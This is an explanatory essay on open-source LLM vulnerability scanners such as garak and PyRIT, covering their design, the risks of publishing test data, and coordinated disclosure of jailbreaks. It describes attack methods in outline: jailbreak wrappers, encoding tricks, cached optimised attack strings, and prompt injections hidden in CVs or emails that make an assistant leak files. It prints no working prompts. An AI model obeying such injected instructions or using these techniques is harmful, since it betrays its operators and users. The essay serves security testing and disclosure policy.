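# Responsible disclosure and ethical limits on test data in open-source LLM vulnerability scanners

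## What an LLM vulnerability scanner contains

An LLM vulnerability scanner is a program that sends many test prompts to a large language model (LLM), or to an application that uses one, and scores the replies for failures. A failure might be a reply that contains malware code, an ethnic slur, a private document or an invented fact. Several of the best-known scanners are open source, so anyone can download the code and much of the attack material.

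This creates two problems for the people who write them. First, a prompt that works as a test also works as an attack, so somebody has to decide when to publish a newly found one. Security researchers often settle this through coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. Second, some test material is harmful regardless of what a model does with it, and a project may have good reason never to distribute it.

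The design comes from network security, where Nmap finds the machines on a network by sending packets and analysing the replies, and Metasploit offers a shared collection of working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the scanner garak, modelled it on Nmap and compared the way contributors add attacks to it with Metasploit. They expected people to use garak during product development, in red teaming after release (attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses), and in independent evaluations. They also wanted security staff with no training in machine learning to be able to do this work, because many published attacks existed only as research code that needed heavy modification before it would run against another model. They add that nobody should run garak on a production system without authorisation.

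### One scan, step by step

Suppose a bakery runs a customer chatbot and has told it never to give out the recipe for its plum cake. A tester wants to know whether customers can get the recipe anyway. (The bakery's rule matters here, since on garak's view a failure presupposes a policy.)

The tester first chooses a generator, garak's name for whatever produces text in response to input. It can be a commercial model, a model on the tester's own machine or any Python function; here it is the chatbot. The documentation in NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* also lists dummy generators that return an empty reply or repeat the prompt, which let a developer test a new component without sending anything to a real model.

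The next component, the probe, tries to elicit one kind of failure. A plum-cake probe would hold a list of prompts that ask for the recipe plainly, inside a story, or as part of a translation exercise. A buff can then alter those prompts before they reach the chatbot, for instance by putting them in lower case, paraphrasing them, or translating them into another language and back. Software testers do something similar when they feed a program many slightly altered inputs to see which break it.

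A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so garak sends each prompt ten times by default, according to NVIDIA's guide to garak. NeMo Auditor, an NVIDIA service that runs garak's probes, sends each prompt three times by default, and a full run still takes about 79,070 requests, according to NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*.

A component called the harness passes the replies to one or more detectors, which check whether a reply shows the failure. The simplest detectors look for words, in this case perhaps "plums", "flour" and "oven". Such a detector will wrongly flag the refusal "I'm sorry, I can't tell you how many plums go into it" and miss the full recipe in French. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that keyword detectors catch a single known problem and do not generalise, so garak also uses classifiers, which are models trained to recognise a type of text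 such as toxic language. Some other scanners use a second language model to judge the replies.

Finally, garak writes its report. If three out of ten replies contain the recipe, the failure rate for that prompt is 30 per cent. One file records every prompt, reply and score, and a separate hit log records only the exchanges in which the model failed. A scan therefore produces a collection of attacks that worked on a particular system, with the replies, and this collection can be more sensitive than the scanner itself.

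### Four scanners and where their attacks come from

garak is NVIDIA's project, with outside contributors, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The consultancy page Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists version 0.17.0, of September 2026, as the latest release. Most of its attacks are stored with the program, but it fetches larger collections from outside hosts such as Hugging Face and generates some attacks during the scan. For the generated ones, Derczynski and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, on conversations in which people had provoked other models into failing, and let it talk to the target for five exchanges at a time. It drew toxic replies from every model they tried, at rates from 1.0 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 per cent for OPT 6.7B, an older open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run).

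PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, comes from Microsoft's AI Red Team and a community of contributors. The package page for Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists version 1.2.1, and Rubinlake's *PyRIT Valuta* lists the licence as MIT. PyRIT began as a toolkit for specialists and now includes a command-line scanner. Users can supply a fixed set of malicious prompts or a template, as SecurityWeek reported when PyRIT launched. PyRIT can generate more prompts from these and change tactics based on the replies.

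Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded promptfoo in 2024. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company (Security Boulevard, *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents*, 2026). The deal had not yet closed then, but promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence. Users can write prompts, expected outputs and scoring rules into a configuration file (Techzine, *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*), and the red-teaming mode generates attack prompts for the application under test. Webster and D'Angelo write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used it. With the sale, garak, PyRIT and promptfoo all belong to companies that also release language models.

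The security company Praetorian developed Augustus and licenses it under Apache 2.0. The page for *Augustus* (2026) covers version 0.14.8, dated 23 July 2026 and since replaced by a newer version, and advertises more than 210 probes. Many probes send stored prompts. In others, one model writes the attack and revises it after each refusal, while another model scores the progress.

### The five parts of the test data

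Test data means everything a scanner ships or fetches to run its tests. It has five parts, and the case for publishing each is different.

The payload is the harmful request, text or code that an attack tries to get the model to accept, repeat or act on. The attack wrapper is the text or transformation around the payload, meant to get it past the model's safeguards. In the bakery's case, the request for the recipe is the payload and the story around it is the wrapper. PyRIT keeps the two separate. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* documents a PyRIT test that encodes a piece of text in one of 17 ways, asks the model to decode it, and checks whether the original text comes back. In the sample run, GPT-4o returned the text in 90 per cent of 20 encoded attempts. The run used a single piece of text, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-4o behaves in general, but it does show that a tester can change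 the payload without changing the wrapper.

A wrapper that works with many payloads can be riskier to publish than any single payload, even though it contains no request itself, because readers can insert their own requests. A payload in the form of a question usually gives the reader little information, but one that contains working malicious code or someone's private details can do harm without a wrapper or a model.

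Scanners also contain attack strings that a program has optimised. The program tries many variations against a model and keeps those that make it more likely to comply. This takes computing time, so scanners often store, or cache, the results. NVIDIA's default configuration runs cached versions of three such attacks, AutoDAN, GCG and TAP, and leaves out the AutoDAN probe that would generate new strings. Publishing a cached string that still works is riskier than publishing a description of the search, because the reader can use the string without the skill or computing time that the search requires. The string may also work on other models, since Derczynski and colleagues describe attacks made with AutoDAN and GCG as highly transferable.

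Reference answers are the correct answers that a scanner stores to compare with a model's output. For example, some garak probes blank out a name in a newspaper article and check whether the model can fill it in. The missing name is the reference answer. If the model supplies it, the model may have memorised the article in training. On a dangerous subject, the reference answer can be the riskiest part of the scanner, because anyone who reads it gets the knowledge without having to jailbreak a model.

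Detector word lists usually carry the least risk because they reveal little beyond what the tester is looking for. However, a list of slurs is abusive on its own, and a list of precise technical terms could help a reader identify the components of something dangerous.

Projects also reuse one another's test data. The default payloads in PyRIT's encoding test, which are slurs and snippets of malicious web code, come from garak. Augustus has probes with the same names as garak's, and Rubinlake reports that PyRIT 1.0 adopted more techniques from garak. If one project's maintainers later reconsider an item and delete it, the copies in other projects remain.

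### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. The person who enters it typically wants the forbidden output. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the wishes of its operator or user. If the bakery also uses a model to sort job applications, an applicant could hide a line in her CV telling the model to rank her first. This would harm the bakery without asking the model for anything its provider forbids.

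garak tests for both. Its "dan" probes include a library of jailbreaks that people have circulated online, and its "latentinjection" probes place stray instructions in CVs, legal passages, reports and texts for translation. The vocabulary is not settled, however. Derczynski and colleagues list the "dan" prompts under prompt injection, and they speak of "direct" injection when the user types the overriding instruction into the chat.

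The narrower usage is more helpful for deciding what to publish. An injection test can often use a harmless payload, such as an instruction to print an agreed phrase, because it only has to show that the model obeyed an instruction it should have ignored. A jailbreak test needs a request that the model would normally refuse, which is how a good deal of harmful material gets into test data. Different people may also be responsible for the fix. An application's builder can often limit what a hidden instruction can do, while a jailbreak more often indicates a problem with the provider's training or filters.

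### Why a scanner's score is not a benchmark result

A benchmark has fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so people can use it to compare two models, or the same model a year apart. garak is meant to discover failures nobody had listed beforehand. Its users choose the probes and settings for each run, and contributors keep adding attacks within the project's contribution rules. Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat the results as a benchmark. They also doubt that benchmarks suit security at all, because developers work to score well on known attacks without much concern for unknown ones, while attackers switch to new methods.

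garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on a probe is better than a lower one, but scores from different probes have no common scale and cannot be meaningfully compared. If the bakery's chatbot passes 90 per cent of the plum-cake prompts and 80 per cent of the malware prompts, it is not necessarily weaker on malware, because the cake prompts may be less effective attacks. Rubinlake reports one partial remedy, a figure in garak's report that places each result relative to a set of reference models. Rubinlake also reports that pass rates drift as the probes get harder, and that nobody should rely on rates more than six months old.

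Comparing two models on the same probe is safer but can still mislead. In NVIDIA's example, an old model, text-babbage-001, failed on only two kinds of encoded text, while the more recent ChatGPT failed on many more. NVIDIA concludes that the newer model is much more susceptible. This is correct but incomplete, because the old model may have passed most of the tests by being unable to decode the messages rather than by resisting them.

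The need for new attacks also affects what a project publishes. A scanner becomes less useful if its attacks stay the same, unlike a benchmark, which needs stable questions so that results can be compared. Rubinlake notes that providers have widely trained their models against the famous "dan" prompts, so a model that passes them may still fall to something newer. Derczynski and colleagues had the same problem with their attack generator, because model developers had already used the conversations behind it to make models safer. They responded by having garak learn from its own successful scans. The most informative attacks for a tester are therefore likely to be recent ones that providers have not yet dealt with, which are also the most useful to an attacker.

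## When a model failure counts as a vulnerability

The hit log from a scan of the bakery's chatbot may include a reply that exposes another customer's order, a reply that contains a swear word, and a good answer that the detector misread. Providers (the companies or groups that develop a model or offer it to users) usually have one process for security vulnerabilities and another, or none, for everything else. How a finder labels a problem therefore affects who reads the report and whether anyone acts on it.

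### Vulnerabilities and flaws

Security specialists define a vulnerability by the damage it allows to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read information, integrity means that only the right people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. If a bakery takes orders through a chatbot, an attacker who reads other customers' orders harms confidentiality, one who changes the price of a cake harms integrity, and one who crashes the chatbot harms availability.

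The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability an identifier so that people in different companies know they are discussing the same one. The list's definition of a vulnerability appears in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which describe it as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because the policy can be implicit, nobody has to have written it down.

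Much of what a scanner finds does not fit the security definition of a vulnerability. A chatbot that invents a refund rule, or describes one ethnic group less kindly than another, may not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed the wider term "flaw" for such cases, meaning unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design. Intent is the model's stated purpose, and scope covers what the model should and should not do, including limitations that its developer admits. A flaw can occur without an attacker, and a vulnerability in a model will often be a flaw as well.

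Cattell and colleagues' proposal depends on the model card, a document that developers publish with a model to describe its uses and limits. Under one of their sample statements of intent, the model should produce images that are safe for work, safe for children and free of demographic bias. A finder who got a gory picture out of that model would submit the prompt, the picture and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The provider would check that the evidence shows what the finder claims, and then whether the behaviour falls within scope. The finder could appeal a rejection to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the provider did not want the finder to see. They also suggest a "common use" clause, under which a use of a general-purpose model comes into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the developer never planned for it.

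The weakness is that the developer writes the card and could reduce its number of flaws by promising less. Cattell and colleagues accept "no protections" as a legitimate scope statement for a language model, with prompt injection out of scope. They also concede that the intent of a base model, released for others to build on, can rule out many reportable flaws, and they give Mistral's as an example. The common-use clause would limit this for popular uses, but they don't specify how popular a use must be, and a rare use can still be dangerous.

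### How the word decides which reports a provider accepts

OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority, which means it may assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities in its own products. Its assignment policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks finders to report through dedicated channels (a later section compares what providers accept there). Finders would therefore report a bug that exposes other users' conversations and a prompt that produces malware through different channels. OpenAI also does not generally reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers, which excludes much of what can go wrong in a hosted chatbot.

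Whether a technique counts as a vulnerability can depend on what the attacker achieves with it. Cattell and colleagues describe a Microsoft bounty programme that excluded prompt injection unless the attack reached privileged information from other users. Under such a rule, a finder who makes an assistant obey a hidden instruction to print an agreed phrase cannot claim a bounty, but one who uses the same weakness to read a stranger's mail can. This gives finders a reason to take an attack further than is needed to prove the weakness exists.

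A provider's answer is not always final. The CVE Program gives the first decision to the numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, which is often the product's supplier. If the reported vulnerability is public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must make its own determination. If the report is private and the authority decides it is not a vulnerability, whoever requested the identifier must use the dispute procedure.

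### Can a model fail without a policy?

Derczynski and colleagues hold that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They see an attack as a conflict between what an application's builder wants and what a user or outside text tries to make the application do, so if nobody knows what the builder wants, there is nothing to violate. They write that getting adversarial content out of a model with no policy may be "bad form" but is not a security issue.

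This argument is sensible. If a bakery's chatbot writes malicious code, that is a failure, but a security company might generate the same code on purpose to train its malware detector. A scanner cannot distinguish the two cases from the text alone. However, the argument works better in some cases than in others.

An AI agent that leaks a private file causes a loss of confidentiality. For example, a bakery might give an assistant access to its mail and documents, and a stranger could send an email with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant send back the plum-cake recipe. This clearly violates the bakery's policy, even if no one ever wrote that policy down. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page lists a similar real case, CVE-2024-3303, in which a prompt injection let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (a restricted discussion of a task or bug) from GitLab, a platform for software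 projects. The entry lists versions of GitLab, not a language model, as the affected products.

Now suppose the customer chatbot swears at someone who asks about opening hours. Derczynski and colleagues require documentation or other explicit knowledge of the builder's intentions, so on a strict reading the chatbot has not failed unless the bakery had mentioned swearing. This seems too strict. Cattell and colleagues allow people to infer a system's intent from product descriptions and community feedback, which would make the reply a flaw. It would still not be a vulnerability, because the CVE Program looks for a security impact, such as greater access for an attacker, and swearing doesn't give an attacker any access. The developer of the underlying model might also reject the report if it never promised that every application would be polite.

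The hard case is an uncensored open-weight model, whose developer has removed the training that made it refuse requests and says so on the model card. If someone asks the model for a fraudulent email in a bank's name and it writes one, it has broken no policy, so garak's developers would not see a failure. Nor is this a flaw under Cattell and colleagues' definition, because the behaviour is in scope. garak will still record hits against such a model. The attack generator of Derczynski and colleagues, for instance, got a toxicity rate of 5.7 per cent from an uncensored version of the Wizard model. That number measures the model's behaviour, and it becomes a failure rate only when someone applies a policy that forbids that behaviour. If a school builds a homework helper on the same model and forbids abusive language, the same replies become failures of the homework helper, even though the model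 itself has not changed.

A person defrauded by an email that a model wrote has no say in the developer's policy, and loses the same money whether the model card forbade fraud, allowed it or did not mention it. If only policy violations count as failures, a developer can eliminate them all by deleting the policy, and careless developers could have better records than careful ones.

Derczynski and colleagues could rightly answer that the word "failure" needs some standard, but that standard can come from outside the operator, as a law against fraud does. They could also answer that harm to outsiders is a matter for law or ethics, not for a security tool. However, the lack of a policy shows at most that nobody has broken a promise about how the model would behave. The output may still be harmful, and a prompt that reliably produces it may still be unsafe to publish. Maintainers therefore need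 to consider harm separately when deciding what to put in a scanner.

### How the CVE Program and CERT/CC have treated AI flaws

The CVE Program has no rule that admits or excludes jailbreaks by name, but some of its general rules favour admitting them. A numbering authority must not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rule lists artificial intelligence as an example. If an authority cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier anyway so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue.

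Under another rule, however, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. Refusal training and content filters are inherently imperfect, so an ordinary jailbreak probably would not count, though a programming error that let any user switch the filter off probably would. These are inferences from a rule that was not written specifically for language models, and an authority could reasonably read it differently.

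The CVE Program has been working on more specific guidance. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, its AI working group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* turns this into a general position by asking whether the model has failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. It compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on. Its one exception is a model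 that somebody deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger produces behaviour the attacker chose, because the poisoned file is a distinct object that users can identify and avoid.

The comparison to a database is persuasive for the leaking assistant, because the bakery can restrict which files the assistant may send, but it is less persuasive for jailbreaks. NVIDIA describes a jailbroken model as applying its parameters as trained, but that is true of every model output, so the description cannot distinguish intended behavior from failure. Many language models are also trained to refuse harmful queries, unlike databases. NVIDIA's own role is relevant too, because it releases models and would receive some of the reports.

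The evidence on the second question is mixed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that Anthropic responded to one reported technique against its model Fable 5 by training an improved classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Providers can sometimes fix a particular jailbreak, then, which counts against treating all jailbreaks as unfixable properties of language models. However, this classifier runs beside the model, which is roughly where NVIDIA says fixes belong.

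The catalogue of weakness types that accompanies the CVE list also separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. According to its prompt injection entry, as reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, the root cause might be a different weakness if the core concern is jailbreaking. There are few precedents. Cattell and colleagues found only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems that they considered relevant, one for an email filter whose scores could help an attacker build a copy of it. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) later sorted entries from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI problems, problems in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI, but still considered it unclear whether the CVE programme could adequately capture AI-related vulnerabilities.

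CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that helps finders and suppliers to coordinate, has taken a somewhat broader view. In 2021 it presented the institute's slides *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. Before that, it had published a vulnerability note on Cylance's malware detector after the company Skylight Cyber found a way to evade it. Cattell and colleagues point out that the problem never received a CVE identifier. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes a newer route, in which reports from a system called FLARE-AI can enter the platform that CERT/CC uses for software vulnerabilities. Staff from CERT/CC and the institute's AI incident team review each report there and arrange disclosure "if warranted". CERT/CC can therefore consider a flaw before anyone has settled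 whether it is a vulnerability.

### Reproducing a failure that happens 2 per cent of the time

Whether or not a failure is called a vulnerability, the recipient of a report will want to reproduce it. This is often simple with ordinary software, because the same input under the same conditions crashes the program each time. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same attack may succeed on only some attempts.

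An attack that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of succeeding at least once in *n* tries. If *p* is 2 per cent, the attack has a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 5 tries and an 86.7 per cent chance in 100. A finder who ran the prompt 100 times has therefore probably seen it work, while a provider who checks it 5 times probably has not and may close the report as impossible to reproduce, even though neither made a mistake in testing. With garak's default of ten tries, the attack would succeed at least once only 18.3 per cent of the time. A provider that wanted a 95 per cent chance of seeing it would need 149 tries.

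A few failed attempts to reproduce an attack are weak evidence that it does not work. If five tries all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 45 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 failed tries, the upper limit falls to about 3 per cent.

How much a 2 per cent failure rate matters depends on who is prompting the model and what it outputs. A customer who triggers the failure by accident may never see it again, but an attacker can have a program repeat the prompt until it works. Under Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks, as Resilient Cyber reports it, a technique that needs many retries and skilled prompting gets a lower score for ease of use. Cattell and colleagues distinguish outputs that a developer cannot accept even once from errors that matter only in bulk, such as a spam filter's occasional misses. They think a report about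 a spam filter is valuable if it gives an easy way to evade the filter, but not if it just lists another message that got through.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. If the tester has set the model to choose the likeliest word every time, 100 tries may be little more than one try repeated. Large scans also tend to overstate the success rates of their best-performing prompts. Suppose a scanner sends 1,000 prompts ten times each, and each prompt has a true success rate of 2 per cent. About 16 prompts will succeed at least twice and appear to have a rate of 20 per cent or more. A finder who picks those 16 from the hit log should run them again before reporting any rate.

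Detectors add errors of their own. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies. If 200 of 10,000 replies are real failures, the detector will flag 180 of them along with 98 of the 9,800 harmless replies, so more than a third of its 278 hits will be false. Derczynski and colleagues warn that estimates of how well garak's detectors perform are fragile and may require people to label replies separately for each model. For a single report, it is usually enough to read the flagged replies, and a sample of the unflagged ones to see what the detector missed.

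A useful report gives the model's exact name and version, the settings that control randomness, any system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and the tools and filters that were active. It also gives the number of tries and successes, and describes how the finder chose the prompt and checked the detector. Cattell and colleagues' template adds sample inputs and outputs, whether the error looks isolated or systematic, and which part of the model card the behaviour contradicts. But at a CVE Program (2026) forum on software bugs found by AI tools, Stig Palmquist of the Comprehensive PURL Archive Network asked for only the detail maintainers need to understand and reproduce the issue, because long machine-written reports had made real findings harder to assess.

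garak's report log supplies much of this, but it cannot store a version number that the provider does not reveal. Cattell and colleagues note that users of hosted models often cannot see which version they are using, and that a problem can no longer be reproduced once the provider has fixed it. Finders should therefore record the date and time of each try, which the provider can compare with its own record of changes to the model.

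## How coordinated disclosure works when the flaw is in a model

Once a finder can reproduce a failure, she has to decide whom to tell and when to make it public. Software security has three basic approaches. Under non-disclosure, the finder and the supplier keep the details private indefinitely, sometimes under a legal agreement. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, including a working example of the attack, without waiting for a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the failure privately first and publishes later.

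The finder must also choose how much to reveal. In CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, limited disclosure means announcing that a flaw exists but withholding the working example or other technical details. Coordinated disclosure typically ends in limited disclosure, although the parties can agree to publish everything. For a scanner project, an advisory that mentions a new jailbreak without giving the prompt would be a limited disclosure, while a public probe containing the prompt would reveal the whole attack.

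### Why many practitioners avoid the word "responsible"

People who use the term "responsible disclosure" disagree about what it requires. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) gave the meaning most suppliers had in mind, which is that the finder tells only the supplier until a patch is out. CERT/CC describes it as telling the supplier that the flaw will be published on a set date, and the supplier must adapt to that date. A finder who publishes an unfixed flaw on day 90, as she told the supplier she would, has followed CERT/CC's version but broken Microsoft's.

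The word "responsible" also makes it easy for each side to accuse the other. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, suppliers call it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders call it irresponsible to leave a flaw unfixed. Microsoft therefore changed the name in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) and kept most of the practice, but allowed earlier publication if attackers were already using the flaw. By then, "responsible" had also been dropped from the title of an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. Its 2014 edition describes disclosure as a process in which suppliers and finders cooperate to reduce risk, and it covers reporting and coordination as well as publication.

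The newer term is also ambiguous. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, calls disclosure "coordinated" only if the supplier always sets the disclosure date, and contrasts this with its own fixed deadlines. But CERT/CC also has a fixed default deadline and calls its work coordinated.

### How software arrived at fixed deadlines

CERT/CC began coordinating reports in 1988 and at first published them only when a fix was available. Schneier (2001) recalled in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that suppliers therefore had no reason to hurry and left many flaws unfixed for years. Frustrated finders began publishing full details on mailing lists. In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing 45 days after a report, whether or not a fix existed. CERT/CC (2000) still refused to distribute exploits, meaning code that carries out an attack, because in its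 experience they helped few people compared with the number harmed by their misuse.

In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed full disclosure for the great damage several computer worms had caused. He argued that finders had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used, and that some worms contained exploit code identical to what had been published. He thought administrators needed a patch but didn't need to know how the attack worked. Schneier replied that suppliers dismiss a flaw as theoretical until somebody demonstrates it, and that publicity makes them fix it.

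Culp and Schneier both wanted the finder to warn the supplier first, and both thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits. They mainly disagreed about whether suppliers would act without the threat of publication. They also differed over testing tools that attackers can use too, a category that includes probes for unfixed jailbreaks. Culp wrote that it would be better not to build a tool if nobody could restrict it to legitimate administrators. Schneier pointed out that most tools have good and bad uses and, when in doubt, preferred to get the information to people who need it, even if attackers get it too.

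Later experience gave some support to deadlines. For over a decade, Google's researchers had let suppliers set the disclosure date, and many fixes took more than six months. Project Zero then introduced a 90-day deadline, and by July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a patch was available. But Project Zero belongs to Google, and it acknowledges that some suppliers put its reports ahead of others. A volunteer who contributes to a scanner has less influence, so a deadline may not work as well for them.

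Disclosure periods are getting shorter. Since 2021, Project Zero had waited an extra 30 days after a timely fix so that users could install it. It ended that wait in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). It will cut its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, because language models help attackers find flaws and turn patches into exploits. Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no default deadline.

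All three policies cover flaws that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI find in other people's software. They do not commit the companies to any deadline for fixing a jailbreak that an outsider reports in Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT.

### One attack, several providers

In coordinated disclosure, someone finds a flaw, reports it, gets it confirmed, keeps it secret from the public (an embargo), waits for a fix and publishes. Each of these six steps works differently when the flaw is in a model.

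Someone who finds a jailbreak may not know which products it affects, as she usually would with a software bug, because the same prompt can work on models from several companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) listed eight services affected by one jailbreak and seven affected by another, with almost the same wording working on each. The finder therefore has to test other models before she knows whom to notify. A scanner makes this easy because she can run the same probe on each model, but she still needs permission to test each service.

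CERT/CC's note shows how much companies' notice of a flaw can vary. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before it published the note on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X on 8 April, 17 days before. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no notification date for Microsoft. According to CERT/CC, various affected companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, so readers cannot tell which companies made which changes.

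When a jailbreak works on several providers' models, reporting it to one provider also gives that provider a working attack on the others' models. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties, partly because it has seen leaks and slower fixes when people shared them. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC informs trusted parties who can contribute to a solution. This approach suits shared jailbreaks better because each provider has to fix its own model, but the finder can still leave out companies whose models resisted the attack.

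Sometimes it isn't clear who should receive the report. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes a weakness in classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The inventors of the method could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of everyone who used it. A jailbreak that exploits a common way of training models to refuse would raise a similar problem, except that the largest providers are easy to identify.

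### Confirmation and the embargo

A provider may reproduce the failure and still deny that it is a vulnerability. When a software supplier tells Project Zero that it won't issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details immediately, reasoning that the report no longer concerns a security bug.

This rule would work badly for jailbreaks, because some providers do not class any jailbreak as a vulnerability but may still change the model in response to a report. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the reported problem was a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and that it would continue to improve the model's protections. A finder should therefore ask the provider whether it plans to change anything, and end the embargo early only if the answer is no.

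An embargo can also fail because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* notes, anyone else who notices the vulnerability can exploit or publish it. In spring 2026 the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In another case, a five-day embargo on a Linux flaw failed within hours because others had independently found the same type of flaw. Both cases involved software bugs. Nobody seems to have counted how often people rediscover jailbreaks, but it may well be common, since anyone with a chat account can look for them.

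Experts disagree about whether to announce that a flaw has been reported. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. Willis (2025) announced the trial and argued that it would not help attackers. CERT/CC advises against such hints because a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can often find it.

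Project Zero's and CERT/CC's positions are closer than they look, because Project Zero names a product and CERT/CC is worried about naming a feature. This difference matters more for jailbreaks. An attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that someone has reported a jailbreak in a model, but might be able to recreate the prompt from a single sentence about the technique. A public request to add a probe can therefore break an embargo if its title describes the technique, even if the contributor has left the prompt out.

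### What counts as a fix

A software supplier usually fixes a flaw by changing the code. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, recognises in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that a model's provider might instead filter inputs or outputs, rewrite the system prompt or retrain the model. Mindgard judges a fix by how well it holds up, and may not accept one that people can get around by rewording the prompt.

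The finder should therefore retest with newly written variants as well as the original prompt. If the original now fails in all 100 tries but the variants succeed in 23 out of 100, the provider has blocked a prompt without fixing the jailbreak. Software disclosure has a precedent for treating incomplete fixes strictly. In 2022 the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from finders and reports them to suppliers, cut its usual 120-day disclosure deadline to 30, 60 or 90 days for flaws left by a faulty patch (TechTarget, *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines*, 2022). The same rule might be too harsh for models. If most fixes leave some variants working, a provider could face one short deadline after another despite making real progress.

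The provider of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, so users don't need the extra month that Project Zero used to allow for installing a patch. Attackers can study a software patch by comparing the source code before and after it. Anand did this with the React web framework and built an exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. With a hosted model, outsiders see only the replies, so attackers can't study the fix this way. Withholding the prompt after a fix is therefore more useful than it would be for open-source software, especially if some variants still work.

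Providers can change a hosted model without changing its version number. If an attack stops working, the finder may not know whether the provider fixed the flaw or changed something else, or whether the attack failed by chance that day. A later update could also make the attack work again. A retest in which the attack fails is therefore evidence only about the model on that date, and the finder may need to repeat it.

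The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded or the altered models they have built from them. Willis describes an "upstream patch gap" in software, the time between a component maker's fix and its arrival in products that use the component. For an open-weight model, this gap may never close. An embargo can give people who run the model time to add filters, but only if someone tells them to.

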